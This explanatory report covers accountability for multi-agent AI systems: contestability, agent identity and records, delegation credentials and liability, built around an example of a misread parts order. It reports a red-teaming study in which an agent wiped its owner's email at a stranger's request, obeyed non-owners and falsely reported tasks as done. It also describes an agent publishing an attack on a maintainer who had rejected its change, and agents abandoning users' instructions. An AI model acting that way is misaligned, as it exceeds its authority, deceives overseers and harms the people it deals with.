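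With *α* = 0.05, *H* = 25, *λ* = 2 and *g* = 1, the ceiling is about 2.6%. But this figure depends on the unit in which rewards are measured. If the rewards were in euros, switching to cents would multiply *λ* and *g* by 100 and lower the ceiling to 0.026%, although the rewards themselves would be the same. Switching to hundreds of euros would raise it to 255%, which is no limit. The formula therefore can't serve as a guarantee unless something fixes the scale of rewards.

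Alqithami tested the framework on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The agents played two games, one about sharing a limited resource and one about contributing to a common pot. Over 87,480 runs, mostly with 10 to 100 agents, the framework reduced violations in 96% of the 324 combinations of conditions, by a median of 11.9%, and barely affected total welfare. When 10% of the agents were hostile, it identified the right main suspect 97% of the time. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the median detection delay, 71 steps in the abstract and 9 in the theoretical section.

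The results for the resource game reveal what did the work. With ten agents, the violation rate fell from 0.520 to 0.411:

| Version of the framework, ten agents | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.520 |
| Penalties only | 0.520 |
| Everything except attribution | 0.520 |
| Patches only | 0.411 |
| Full framework | 0.411 |

Blocking the actions of the right agents accounted for the whole improvement. Penalties made no difference, although the theorem relies on them and these agents were built to maximise rewards. The full framework still left many violations, with a rate of 0.634 for 100 agents. A fixed limit on every agent's requests, which Alqithami included as an ideal benchmark, removed all violations and slightly raised welfare, but a designer can set such a limit only when they know in advance which actions to forbid.

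Language-model agents differ from these players in ways that affect every part of the framework. A deployed agent usually receives no step-by-step reward that a supervisor could reduce. Its behaviour can change abruptly with a new prompt or model, contrary to the assumption that changes fade. Software can count greedy requests more easily than it can judge whether a message is misleading. The ledger's fingerprints could help show that nobody had altered a message, but not what "10 lots" meant. Alqithami did not simulate the cryptography that protects them. Patches are the closest to current practice, since a firm can already block its own agent's payments above a limit. In the parts case, each of the four firms could do this for its own agent, but no supervisor would have the authority to do it for all four.

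## Contestability: how a joint decision can be challenged

Contestability is the practical possibility of challenging a decision and having it changed. It requires more than having someone who must answer questions. For example, B could give firm A a full and honest account of the order for 10,000 parts and still leave A with all of them.

### Why an explanation is not enough

An explanation is not enough to make a decision contestable, and it is not always necessary. If C refuses to take back the 9,000 extra parts, A gains little from knowing exactly how "10 lots" became 10,000. People who buy shoes online in the EU can usually return them within 14 days without giving or receiving a reason.

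Explanations matter when a challenger has to persuade someone that a decision was wrong. Sanchez and Yu (2026) argue in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that a description of how a system reached its result is irrelevant to a challenge if it leaves out the values or standards behind the result. For example, besides knowing that B's agent treated a lot as 1,000 parts, A's staff need to know where that figure came from and whether B was entitled to use it.

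People can also have a right to appeal but hardly ever use it. In 2023, families of American patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that patients won about 90% of their appeals against refusals of care, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides what it covers. If the alleged figures are right, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, since patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

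### What a challenge needs

Someone who wants a decision changed needs at least five things: notice of the decision, reasons for it, standing (recognition as someone entitled to object), a person or agent with the power to change the result, and enough time before the effects become irreversible.

Suppose C ships the parts on the afternoon of the order and D pays the next morning. A learns of the mistake only when the parts arrive a day later.

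| Condition | What happened | What would have met the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A found out on delivery | B's agent sends A a confirmation before ordering from C |
| Reasons | Only B's log showed the conversion | The confirmation reads "10 lots = 10,000 parts" |
| Standing | A had a contract only with B | The firms agree that the final buyer can dispute any step |
| Power to change the result | C's staff could not override their agent | C names someone who can cancel orders |
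| Time | The parts and the money had already gone | C holds orders above 2,000 parts for four hours |

A challenge can fail if any of the five conditions is missing. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%. In the parts case, a single confirmation message would have provided notice, reasons and time, if someone at A had read it.

Joint decisions add two difficulties. First, A has to work out which step to challenge, and each firm can reply that its own step was correct given the one before. Second, if a challenge succeeds, everyone who acted on the decision has to be told. If C cancels the order but nobody tells D, D's agent still has an invoice that matches an order, so it pays.

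### Designing systems that people can challenge

The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 that to meet a right to human intervention, companies have to design their systems so that people can intervene effectively, not just add a person at the end. He called this approach contestability by design.

Kars Alfrink and colleagues developed this idea in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), drawing on earlier research. They list five features of a contestable system: built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. In the parts case, B could limit the size of orders, let A's staff edit an order before it goes out, show how it converted the units, appoint someone to handle complaints, and let an auditor test its agent with ambiguous orders.

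Alfrink and colleagues also recommend practices for developers, such as involving people who disagree about what the system should do. Sanchez and Yu cite an argument by Bamberger, Mulligan and Wang that people should be able to challenge how a system is configured as well as its individual outputs. If A can dispute only single orders, it can't make B's agent confirm units in future. But nobody designed the network of four firms as a whole, so even if each firm followed this advice, A might still have nobody who can reverse the purchase.

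### Rights to explanation and review in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

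The Court of Justice of the EU applied Article 22 of the GDPR to two companies in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. A German credit agency had scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a lender had refused her a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency could have said that the lender made the decision, and the lender might have been unable to explain much about the score. The same reasoning could apply when one firm's agent acts on the output of another's. A company can avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, but a commentary on Mondaq stresses that this person must really consider the case.

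*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned a phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to a review of the year's judgments on Mondaq, the Court held that people in her position must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision and how. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may be. The Court linked this right to the right to contest the decision. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for contesting decisions, but insufficient without genuine human oversight and rights to challenge.

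Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions made partly by people. It applies when a company or public body relies on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't itself entitle them to have the decision reviewed.

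It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives no later date for Article 86. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, though a claimant could reply that lawmakers postponed companies' duties but not this right.

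Article 22 of the GDPR applies now, though lawmakers may change it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewording that the campaign group EDRi (2026) describes as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomes an early draft by the member states that dropped the change. The member states agreed a position on the wider package in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own. On 10 November, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the member states' text as a negotiating position.

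None of these rights helps firm A, because the GDPR protects individuals and ordering parts is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. A has to rely on its contract with B.

### How agents can challenge one another

An agent inside the network may be able to raise a problem before any person hears of it. It can object by giving a reason and leaving the decision to the other agent. If it has a veto, it can stop the action. It can also escalate, which puts the action on hold until a person decides. In the parts case, C's agent could have objected that the order was unusually large, and D's agent could have asked a person before paying.

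Vetoes protect a lone dissenter but can stop a large group from acting. If each of ten agents mistakenly vetoes 5% of good proposals, independently of the others, the group blocks about 40% of them. Agents also need a rule for what happens when nobody replies, because the time to object can be short. In July 2026, one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. Escalating to a person avoids both problems if someone is available, which is doubtful when agents work through the night.

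Another option is to appoint an arbiter. When Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, the agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each was new and valid. An arbiter can often test whether a reported flaw is real by running the code. It would have more trouble resolving a disagreement between two firms about the meaning of "lot", because no test of the parts would settle it.

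Sanchez and Yu consider contestability a human concept but argue that its mechanisms matter among agents too. An orchestrator that can question and redirect other agents is more likely to stop a silent failure from spreading.

### Working out which arguments stand

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a method for deciding which arguments survive a dispute. His framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Suppose the firms' agents put forward these three:

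- *c*: C should take back 9,000 parts, because A wanted only 1,000.
- *b*: C need not take them back, because valid orders are final.
- *a*: The firms' contract lets a buyer cancel a misread order within 24 hours.

Here *a* attacks *b*, and *b* attacks *c*. A set of arguments *S* defends an argument if *S* attacks everything that attacks it. Let *F*(*S*) be all the arguments that *S* defends. We start with the empty set and apply *F* until nothing changes:

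*F*(∅) = {*a*}

*F*({*a*}) = {*a*, *c*}

*F*({*a*, *c*}) = {*a*, *c*}

The first step accepts *a* because nothing attacks it. The second adds *c* because *a* defeats the only argument against *c*. Together, *a* and *c* form the grounded extension, which means C should take the parts back.

Now suppose C's agent adds argument *d*, that more than 24 hours have passed. *d* stands and defeats *a*, so *b* stands again and defeats *c*. A loses because it learned of the order too late, even though the order was still mistaken.

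The method can also show that a dispute needs outside evidence. If one agent argues that a lot is 100 parts and another argues that it is 1,000, the two arguments attack each other and the grounded extension contains neither. The agents then need evidence such as a definition in the contract to decide between them.

Dung's method doesn't check whether arguments are true, so it accepts a false argument if nobody attacks it. An agent could therefore win by producing more arguments than its opponent has time to answer. Whoever runs the procedure would have to verify facts and limit how much each side can submit.

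Gabriel Freedman and colleagues combined this approach with language models in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2025). A model generates arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength, and a fixed formula calculates the verdict. A person who disagrees can change a strength or add an argument, and the formula recalculates the verdict. They still can't see why the model chose the original strengths.

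### Do groups of agents listen to dissent?

An agent's objection achieves nothing if the others ignore it. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone in a group knows favour the wrong choice. Suppose four agents are hiring. All four know the same three points in favour of candidate X, and each also knows a different point in favour of Y. Each agent therefore knows more points for X, but together they know four for Y and only three for X. If the points are equally important, the group should hire Y, but it will discover this only if the agents mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

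Anthropic had groups of four Claude agents discuss such decisions and then vote, in 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes. For the other models, the figure was between 17% and 36%. If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would pick the better option 31% of the time, so groups of most models did little or no better than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models were able to make the decision itself.

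An operator can't tell from the votes alone whether agents failed to share facts or shared them and had them dismissed, and the two problems need different remedies. To bring out unshared facts, the operator could ask each agent, before the discussion, for anything the others might not know. To stop agents from dismissing a dissenter, the operator could require them to answer each objection before they vote.

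But agents that believe every dissenter would be easy to deceive. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. It could discover the liar only by noticing that the reports contradicted one another. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. (The two figures of 85% are a coincidence: one counts groups and the other single decisions.)

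Making agents generally more sceptical might improve their results with the lying scout but worsen them on the hidden-profile tasks. Anthropic points out that human institutions handle this by making trust conditional. A court discounts testimony from witnesses with something to gain but protects a lone witness. Agents could similarly ask a dissenter for evidence they can check. In the parts case, an agent that claimed that a lot was 100 parts could point to A's catalogue.

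### Debate and conformity

Developers often have agents debate a question, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues separated the effect of debate from that of majority voting. Across seven sets of test questions, voting alone accounted for most of the improvement. They also proved that, in their mathematical model of debate, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. Agents move towards what they hear whether it is right or wrong, so on average corrections and new mistakes cancel out. Debate did help when the researchers changed the procedure to favour corrections.

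*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), by Andrea Wynn and colleagues, found that debate can reduce accuracy, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Agents often gave up correct answers to agree with the others. Zhiyuan Weng and colleagues (2025) found conformity in all the models they tested. How much the models conformed depended on the size of the majority and how long the agents had interacted. They conformed less when asked to reflect on their answers.

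Debate looks more promising when the debaters have to disagree and someone else decides. In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who could not read the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. This setup is closer to a dispute between firms, where each agent defends its own side. The judge still needs a way to check quotations, which the experiment provided.

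Agents can also agree without social pressure. When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to create something impressive, over half chose one of the same two kinds of program. They could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures. If a company has a copy of its agent review a disputed decision, the copy may therefore repeat the original mistake. A reviewer built on another model, or one with information that the first agent lacked, is more likely to reach a different answer.

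### More decisions than people can review

Suppose a network makes 1,000 decisions an hour and a human reviewer needs ten minutes for each. One reviewer can check six an hour, or 0.6% of them, and checking them all would take 167 people working continuously. If the company told the reviewer to go faster, it would risk making them a moral crumple zone, like the employee who has to approve 400 purchases a day.

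One alternative is to review only the decisions that someone challenges. If people challenge 2% of all decisions, 20 cases arrive each hour and four reviewers can keep up. But as the UnitedHealth allegations suggest, a low number of challenges doesn't mean that few decisions are wrong.

Sampling can uncover mistakes that nobody challenges. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong. In a 40-hour week, the reviewer reads 240 random cases out of 40,000 and finds about 12 mistakes. That is enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, but it leaves nearly 2,000 people or firms with an uncorrected wrong decision.

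Sanchez and Yu recommend choosing cases deliberately, such as those the system found hardest to decide or those that affect high-risk groups. Suppose software flags 100 decisions an hour, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. A reviewer who reads six flagged cases an hour finds 2.4 mistakes on average, compared with 0.3 in a random sample. However, this check would miss mistakes that look normal. In the parts case, the order was valid and the invoice matched it, so the software might flag neither. A company should therefore keep some random checks. It could also mix in decisions it knows to be wrong, to see whether its reviewers notice.

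Delaying irreversible actions gives people time to object. A delay is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose holding a large order for four hours costs €20, one large order in 200 is wrong, each wrong order causes a loss of €9,000, and the delay lets someone catch half of them. The delay then prevents an average loss of €22.50 per order, slightly more than it costs. If a wrong order would cause a loss of only €500, the delay would prevent an average loss of €1.25 and would not be worthwhile. If every agent in a chain adds its own delay, the total wait can become impractically long. A single delay just before the first irreversible step, such as shipping, would usually be enough if everyone concerned receives notice.

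Group challenges suit recurring mistakes. If B's agent misreads "lot" in every order, its customers could contest the conversion rule once instead of disputing each order. Sanchez and Yu suggest grouping decisions that follow the same logic, which would let a reviewer correct them together. The GDPR also lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf. But each customer sees only its own order, so B or a regulator would have to look for the pattern. A group ruling can also be wrong for individual members, such as a customer who really did want 1,000 parts per lot.

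Affected people could also have their own agents. A's agent could read every confirmation within seconds and object to a wrong quantity before C ships anything. This would help people who lack the time or knowledge to complain, but it could overwhelm the reviewers. If agents challenged 30% of the 1,000 hourly decisions, the company would need 50 reviewers instead of four. It might then use agents to answer the objections too, and people would need a way to challenge those answers.

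Companies could also dismiss automated challenges as abuse. In *Brillen Rottler* (March 2026), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian man who, according to Mondaq, subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. The Court ruled that a company can refuse such a request if it proves that the person made it only to create a ground for compensation. Lewis Silkin notes that the member states also want companies to be able to reject large numbers of near-identical requests if someone sends them solely to cause harm. An agent that sends many similar but sincere objections should pass both tests, although its owner may have to argue that it does.

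An agent might also drop a challenge that its principal would have pursued, much as the agents that lost the programming-language contest gave up their users' instructions. A person who relies on an agent to object should therefore be able to see what it has conceded and reopen the matter while the decision can still be changed.

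## Identity and records: tracing an action back to its source

Firm A at least knows it dealt with firm B, so it has somewhere to send a complaint. An agent on the open internet may give no clue to who runs it. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors.

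Shambaugh could read the agent's posts, but he couldn't tell who had set it up, what instructions it had, or whether a person had asked for the attack. Nothing tied the agent's account to a person or company that would have to answer for it. Someone later claimed to run the agent but stayed anonymous, so outsiders still couldn't check who ran it.

### What each record should contain

To reconstruct a joint action, an investigator needs to know five things about each step. For the order that B's agent placed in the parts case, the record might look like this:

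| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Instance 4172 of B's coordinating agent, with its model version and instructions |
| For whom? | Firm B, which was buying for firm A |
| Under what authority? | A signed permission from A's agent to spend up to $4,500 |
| On what input? | A's message, "10 lots", and B's setting of 1,000 parts per lot |
| With what effect? | C's system confirmed an order for 10,000 parts |

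The first row names an instance, not just a model, because thousands of instances of one model may be running at once for different people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as a model and its basic software running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. The input has to include B's setting as well as A's message, because the message alone would not show how 10 lots became 10,000 parts.

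Each record also needs a reference to the step before it, or nobody can put the records in sequence. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has a common way of doing this, in which software writes a "span" for each operation with its start and end times. All the spans in one job carry the same trace identifier, and each span carries the identifier of the operation that started it. If the four firms passed the trace identifier along with the order, they could later find the matching entries in their logs.

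OpenTelemetry also has conventions for AI agents, which standardise the labels for details such as the agent's name, the model and the tool it called. In early 2026 the project still marked these conventions as in development. By default they leave out the full text of messages, since it may be sensitive, so a firm that relied on the default settings would not record the words "10 lots". Developers use such traces mainly to find faults and measure performance, and a trace can follow the conventions without recording who authorised the action.

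### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

An agent can have a known owner and still act for someone else. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when 20 AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run commands on its own virtual computer and send email and Discord messages. Each had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could message it too.

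In one case, Shapira asked a colleague's agent, Ash, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, and Shapira asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. Ash lost access to its email, and nobody had properly verified that the password was gone.

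Ash asked for confirmation before a drastic step, as many safety guidelines recommend, but it asked the person making the request instead of its owner, whose email set-up it was about to destroy. In other cases, agents followed instructions from non-owners without authorisation, or weaknesses let people impersonate someone else. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as proof of authority.

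These cases do not show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's message channels. Still, an agent that deals with other firms has to accept messages from people and agents that its owner doesn't control.

The study also found that, in several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer contradicted their reports. The record of an effect should therefore come from the system that the agent acted on, as it does in the table above. The agents could also edit every file in their workspace, including their memory and their own instructions, so an operator who wants reliable evidence has to store the records where the agent can't change them.

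### Passing on authority to spend $5,000

A delegation credential is a signed statement that its holder may do certain things on someone's behalf for a limited time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from ownership, which binds an agent to the person responsible for it. In its example, Alice owns an agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. When that period ends, the permission expires, but Alice still owns the agent.

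Suppose that in the parts case each part costs $0.40, so the 1,000 parts that A needs should cost $400. A's buying agent makes many purchases, and A gives it a larger budget than this order requires. The credentials then pass along the chain as follows:

1. Firm A signs a credential that lets its agent spend up to $5,000 on parts by Friday.
2. A's agent signs one that lets B's agent spend up to $4,500.
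3. B's agent signs one that lets D's payment agent pay C up to $4,200.
4. D's agent checks every signature back to firm A. It also checks that each signer held the previous credential, that no limit is higher than the one before, and that no credential has expired or been cancelled.

Each of the three limits can be no higher than the one before it (*L*₃ ≤ *L*₂ ≤ *L*₁), and D's agent may pay at most *L*₃, or $4,200. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call this narrowing of authority "privilege attenuation" in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. It limits the damage if someone takes over an agent near the end of the chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would require systems to check the whole chain and forbid any agent to pass on more authority than it holds.

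The check catches some errors and misses others:

| What goes wrong | Does D's agent notice? |
|---|---|
| C sends an invoice for $6,000 | Yes, it is above the limit |
| B's agent changes the figure in its own credential to $8,000 | Yes, the signature no longer matches |
| The invoice arrives on Saturday | Yes, the authority has expired |
| A's agent gives another buyer a second credential for $4,500, and both buyers spend all of it | No, unless someone keeps a running total |
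| B's agent orders 10,000 parts for $4,000 | No |

In the fourth row, each credential is within A's limit of $5,000, but together they allow $9,000. D's agent sees only one chain, so A or its bank would have to track the total.

The last row shows the error from the parts case. The invoice is for $4,000, every signature is valid, and A has paid ten times what it intended. Had the parts cost $4 each, the invoice would have been for $40,000 and the check would have stopped it. A credential for this order alone, with a limit of $500, would have stopped it too. Credentials therefore catch a misunderstanding only if it breaks a limit. A could also prevent the mistake with a limit of "no more than 1,000 individual parts", but "no more than 10 lots" would pass the ambiguity down the chain.

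*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when one agent passes a task to another, the second should reply with a structured statement of what it believes it is allowed to do, which the first agent or its user approves before work starts. In the paper's example, an accounting agent answers a request for financial data by listing the dataset and the columns it will read. Like the confirmation message suggested earlier, a reply that gave the number of individual parts would let A's agent catch the misreading. The signatures would then prove that A had approved the right number.

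### Standards, drafts and actual use

South and colleagues build on two established standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to their account on another, for example so that a calendar can read their flight bookings. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is, through a provider such as Google. South and colleagues would add two tokens (small signed data files) to the one that already identifies the user. The first describes the agent, and the second, signed by the user, links the user to the agent and sets out what the agent may do and until when. A shop's website could check all three tokens before accepting an agent's order.

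They also warn against relying on limits written in ordinary language, because a model may misread a phrase like "sensitive data" or an attacker may persuade it to ignore the limit. They propose that users describe what they want in plain words and a model translate this into formal rules, which the user reviews and other software enforces. The user may still overlook a mistake in the translation.

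Chan and colleagues describe a broader set of tools. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company, much as a number plate and a registry link a car to a driver. Certification supports claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data. An agent ID identifies one instance and can carry both kinds of information. If an agent split a harmful task among sub-agents, the sub-agents' IDs could link them to the agent that created them.

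Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 for communication between agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do, and agents track work through a shared description of each task. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that A2A accepts a task as complete without verifying the result and has no standard place for a chain of signatures. An agent card is therefore closer to an advertisement than to proof of authority. AP2, another protocol they examine, more closely resembles the credentials in the example above. It lets a principal sign a "mandate" that authorises an agent to spend money. The mandate caps the possible loss and leaves a record that the principal can't easily disown. However, AP2 does not check whether the agent bought the right thing.

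In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes support for industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. More than 600 people and organisations responded to a paper on agent identity published the same month. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* covers the ten design principles that followed, dated 27 October. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A log that the agent can't alter should record what it does. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle,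 and it has yet to publish its practical guide.

| Proposal or standard | What it offers | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | Login and limited access to accounts | Published standards, in wide use |
| A2A | Descriptions of agents and tasks | Published protocol, with few known uses between firms |
| AP2 | Signed permission to spend | Published protocol that does not check what the agent bought |
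| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Common labels for traces | In development as of early 2026 |
| Delegation tokens of South and colleagues; *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* | Proof of who authorised an agent | Research proposals |
| NIST's principles | Goals for designers | Published, with a practical guide to follow |

The entry on A2A reflects how rarely firms connect their agents to one another, as Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026. *AI Identity*, a survey, concluded in April 2026 that no technical standard covers a delegation from start to finish. A firm can use the most common standards to confirm that A authorised its own agent, but if it wants proof of every later step, it has to build part of the system itself.

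Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes a NIST warning from August about early users who share credentials with their agents or give them overly broad access. If an employee lets an agent order from a supplier using the employee's own password, the supplier's log shows only the employee, so nobody can tell from it whether the person or the agent placed the order. Giving each agent a separate login would solve this without any new standard.

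### Surveillance and anonymity

Records that make agents traceable also make their users traceable. A personal agent might book a clinic appointment, search for a divorce lawyer and apply for a job in one afternoon. South and colleagues note that if the agent logs in through the same provider each time, that provider can link the visits and build a profile of the user. Chan and colleagues add that leaked logs would help attackers choose valuable targets, and that less anonymity could endanger people or discourage whistleblowers.

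One reply is selective disclosure, which lets a user or agent prove one fact without revealing others. Verifiable credentials, a standard from the web's main standards body, W3C, support this. The clinic's system could learn that the agent acts for a real, insured adult without learning who its other contacts are. The agent could also use a different identifier with each service, so that services could not match their records. But this would also weaken tracing, because an investigator could no longer follow an agent that had harmed several victims.

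Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and reveal it only under certain conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. In the Matplotlib case, an intermediary could have passed on Shambaugh's complaint and kept the owner's name in case he went to court. But the rules for disclosure would be hard to write. An agent that posts evidence of fraud for a frightened employee also attacks people by name, and those people would have reason to demand the employee's identity. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request an identity and when, and they accept that identity binding will not suit every use of agents.

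An intermediary can also be hacked or misuse what it knows. The case for binding is therefore strongest where an agent can do serious harm, for example by spending other people's money, and weak where it only reads public web pages.

### Trade secrets and cost

Firms have commercial reasons to keep records private. B makes money by finding suppliers, and if A could see the whole chain, it might buy directly from C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each firm check the next one and sign a report on the result. C would prove to B that it had delivered, and B would send A a signed summary. A would then rely on B's ability to check C, which an outside auditor could certify.

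A's agent could instead ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. B might prove that it had paid C no more than $4,200 while hiding the exact price. These proofs work for statements that can be expressed exactly. B could also prove that its agent had correctly multiplied 10 by 1,000, but that proof would not help A.

The checks also take time and computing power. If verifying one link cost $0.02, three links would add a negligible $0.06 to a $400 order but more than double the price of a $0.05 search. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents skip the full procedure for small, low-risk tasks. But they worry that competition will push agents to skip it for large tasks too, and that only wealthier users will pay for safety, so they want checks to be compulsory for some kinds of task, such as financial transactions.

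### False assurance

A valid credential can make people trust an agent more than they should. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign actors used a stolen signing key to create tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The tokens' signatures would have passed an ordinary check because the key was real. NIST's new guidance on protecting such keys covers automated services as well as people, and recommends logging token use and having a procedure to cancel tokens.

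Certificates can mislead even when they haven't been stolen. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. In 2009, Benjamin Edelman found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, probably because dubious sites had more to gain from one. Certificates for agents could become misleading in the same way unless somebody checks the certifiers.

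Developers can make some claims harder to fake. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a working prototype that verifies the operator through biometric data, such as a fingerprint, and uses the agent's program as part of the agent's identity. If someone replaces the program, the check fails. But a language model's behavior also depends on what it reads. Ash could have passed such a test both before and after it agreed to reset its email, since nobody had replaced its software.

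No credential can guarantee how an agent will behave, so it is more useful to tie the identifier to a party that has to answer for the agent. If A's agent carries A's verified identity, a supplier doesn't need to predict every mistake, because it knows whom to hold responsible. This works only if the party is real and has something to lose. If the identifier leads to a newly registered company with no assets, a victim is little better off than Shambaugh was.

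### Records held by several companies

Even good records may be scattered, as they are across the four firms in the parts case. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure that single firms can't supply for themselves. Without such standards, the agent called "agent 4172" in B's log might appear under another name in C's.

The firms could keep their own logs and exchange a digital fingerprint of each record when they create it. This avoids a common database, which would bring back the problems of surveillance and trade secrets. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about a detailed record, but changing a single character of the record produces a completely different fingerprint. If A later disputes the order, B discloses only the relevant record, and A checks it against the fingerprint it received at the time.

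A firm could still leave out an inconvenient step from the start, and no fingerprint would exist to expose the omission. It could also delete its records before anyone complains. The firms would therefore have to agree in advance which steps to record, how long to keep the records, and which disputes entitle another firm to see them. They could also check for missing steps by comparing the logs of firms that deal directly with each other, since every order C received from B should appear in B's log as sent.

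## Liability: who pays when several parties' agents cause harm

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Even if complete records showed firm A exactly how its order became 10,000 parts, A would still have 9,000 parts it doesn't want. If each part costs $10 and A can't return or resell the extra ones, it has lost $90,000 and wants someone else to pay.

A's best claim is probably against B, for breach of contract. If a court decides that "10 lots" meant 1,000 parts, B did not deliver what it promised, and A doesn't have to prove that B was careless. But the contract may cap B's liability, or B may be unable to pay. A has no contract with C or D, so it needs other grounds for suing them.

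### How existing law would treat the four firms

A could sue for negligence. It would generally have to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). B could easily have confirmed the unit. The case against C is weaker, because suppliers don't normally have to question a valid order, and D may have had no duty to compare the invoice with A's original message. A's ambiguous wording could reduce its award.

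A faces a further obstacle because its loss is purely financial. Courts in the United States and England often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence unless the parties had a special relationship. This rule would probably protect C, which had never dealt with A, and it might also protect D.

Negligence becomes harder to apply when agents choose their partners at runtime. If A's agent found B's on the open web, A's managers could not have foreseen the particular misreading, because they had never heard of B. A court could instead consider whether the managers had set sensible rules for choosing partners. But if all four firms took reasonable care and the mistake happened anyway, A would bear the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if care can't remove the risk to third parties.

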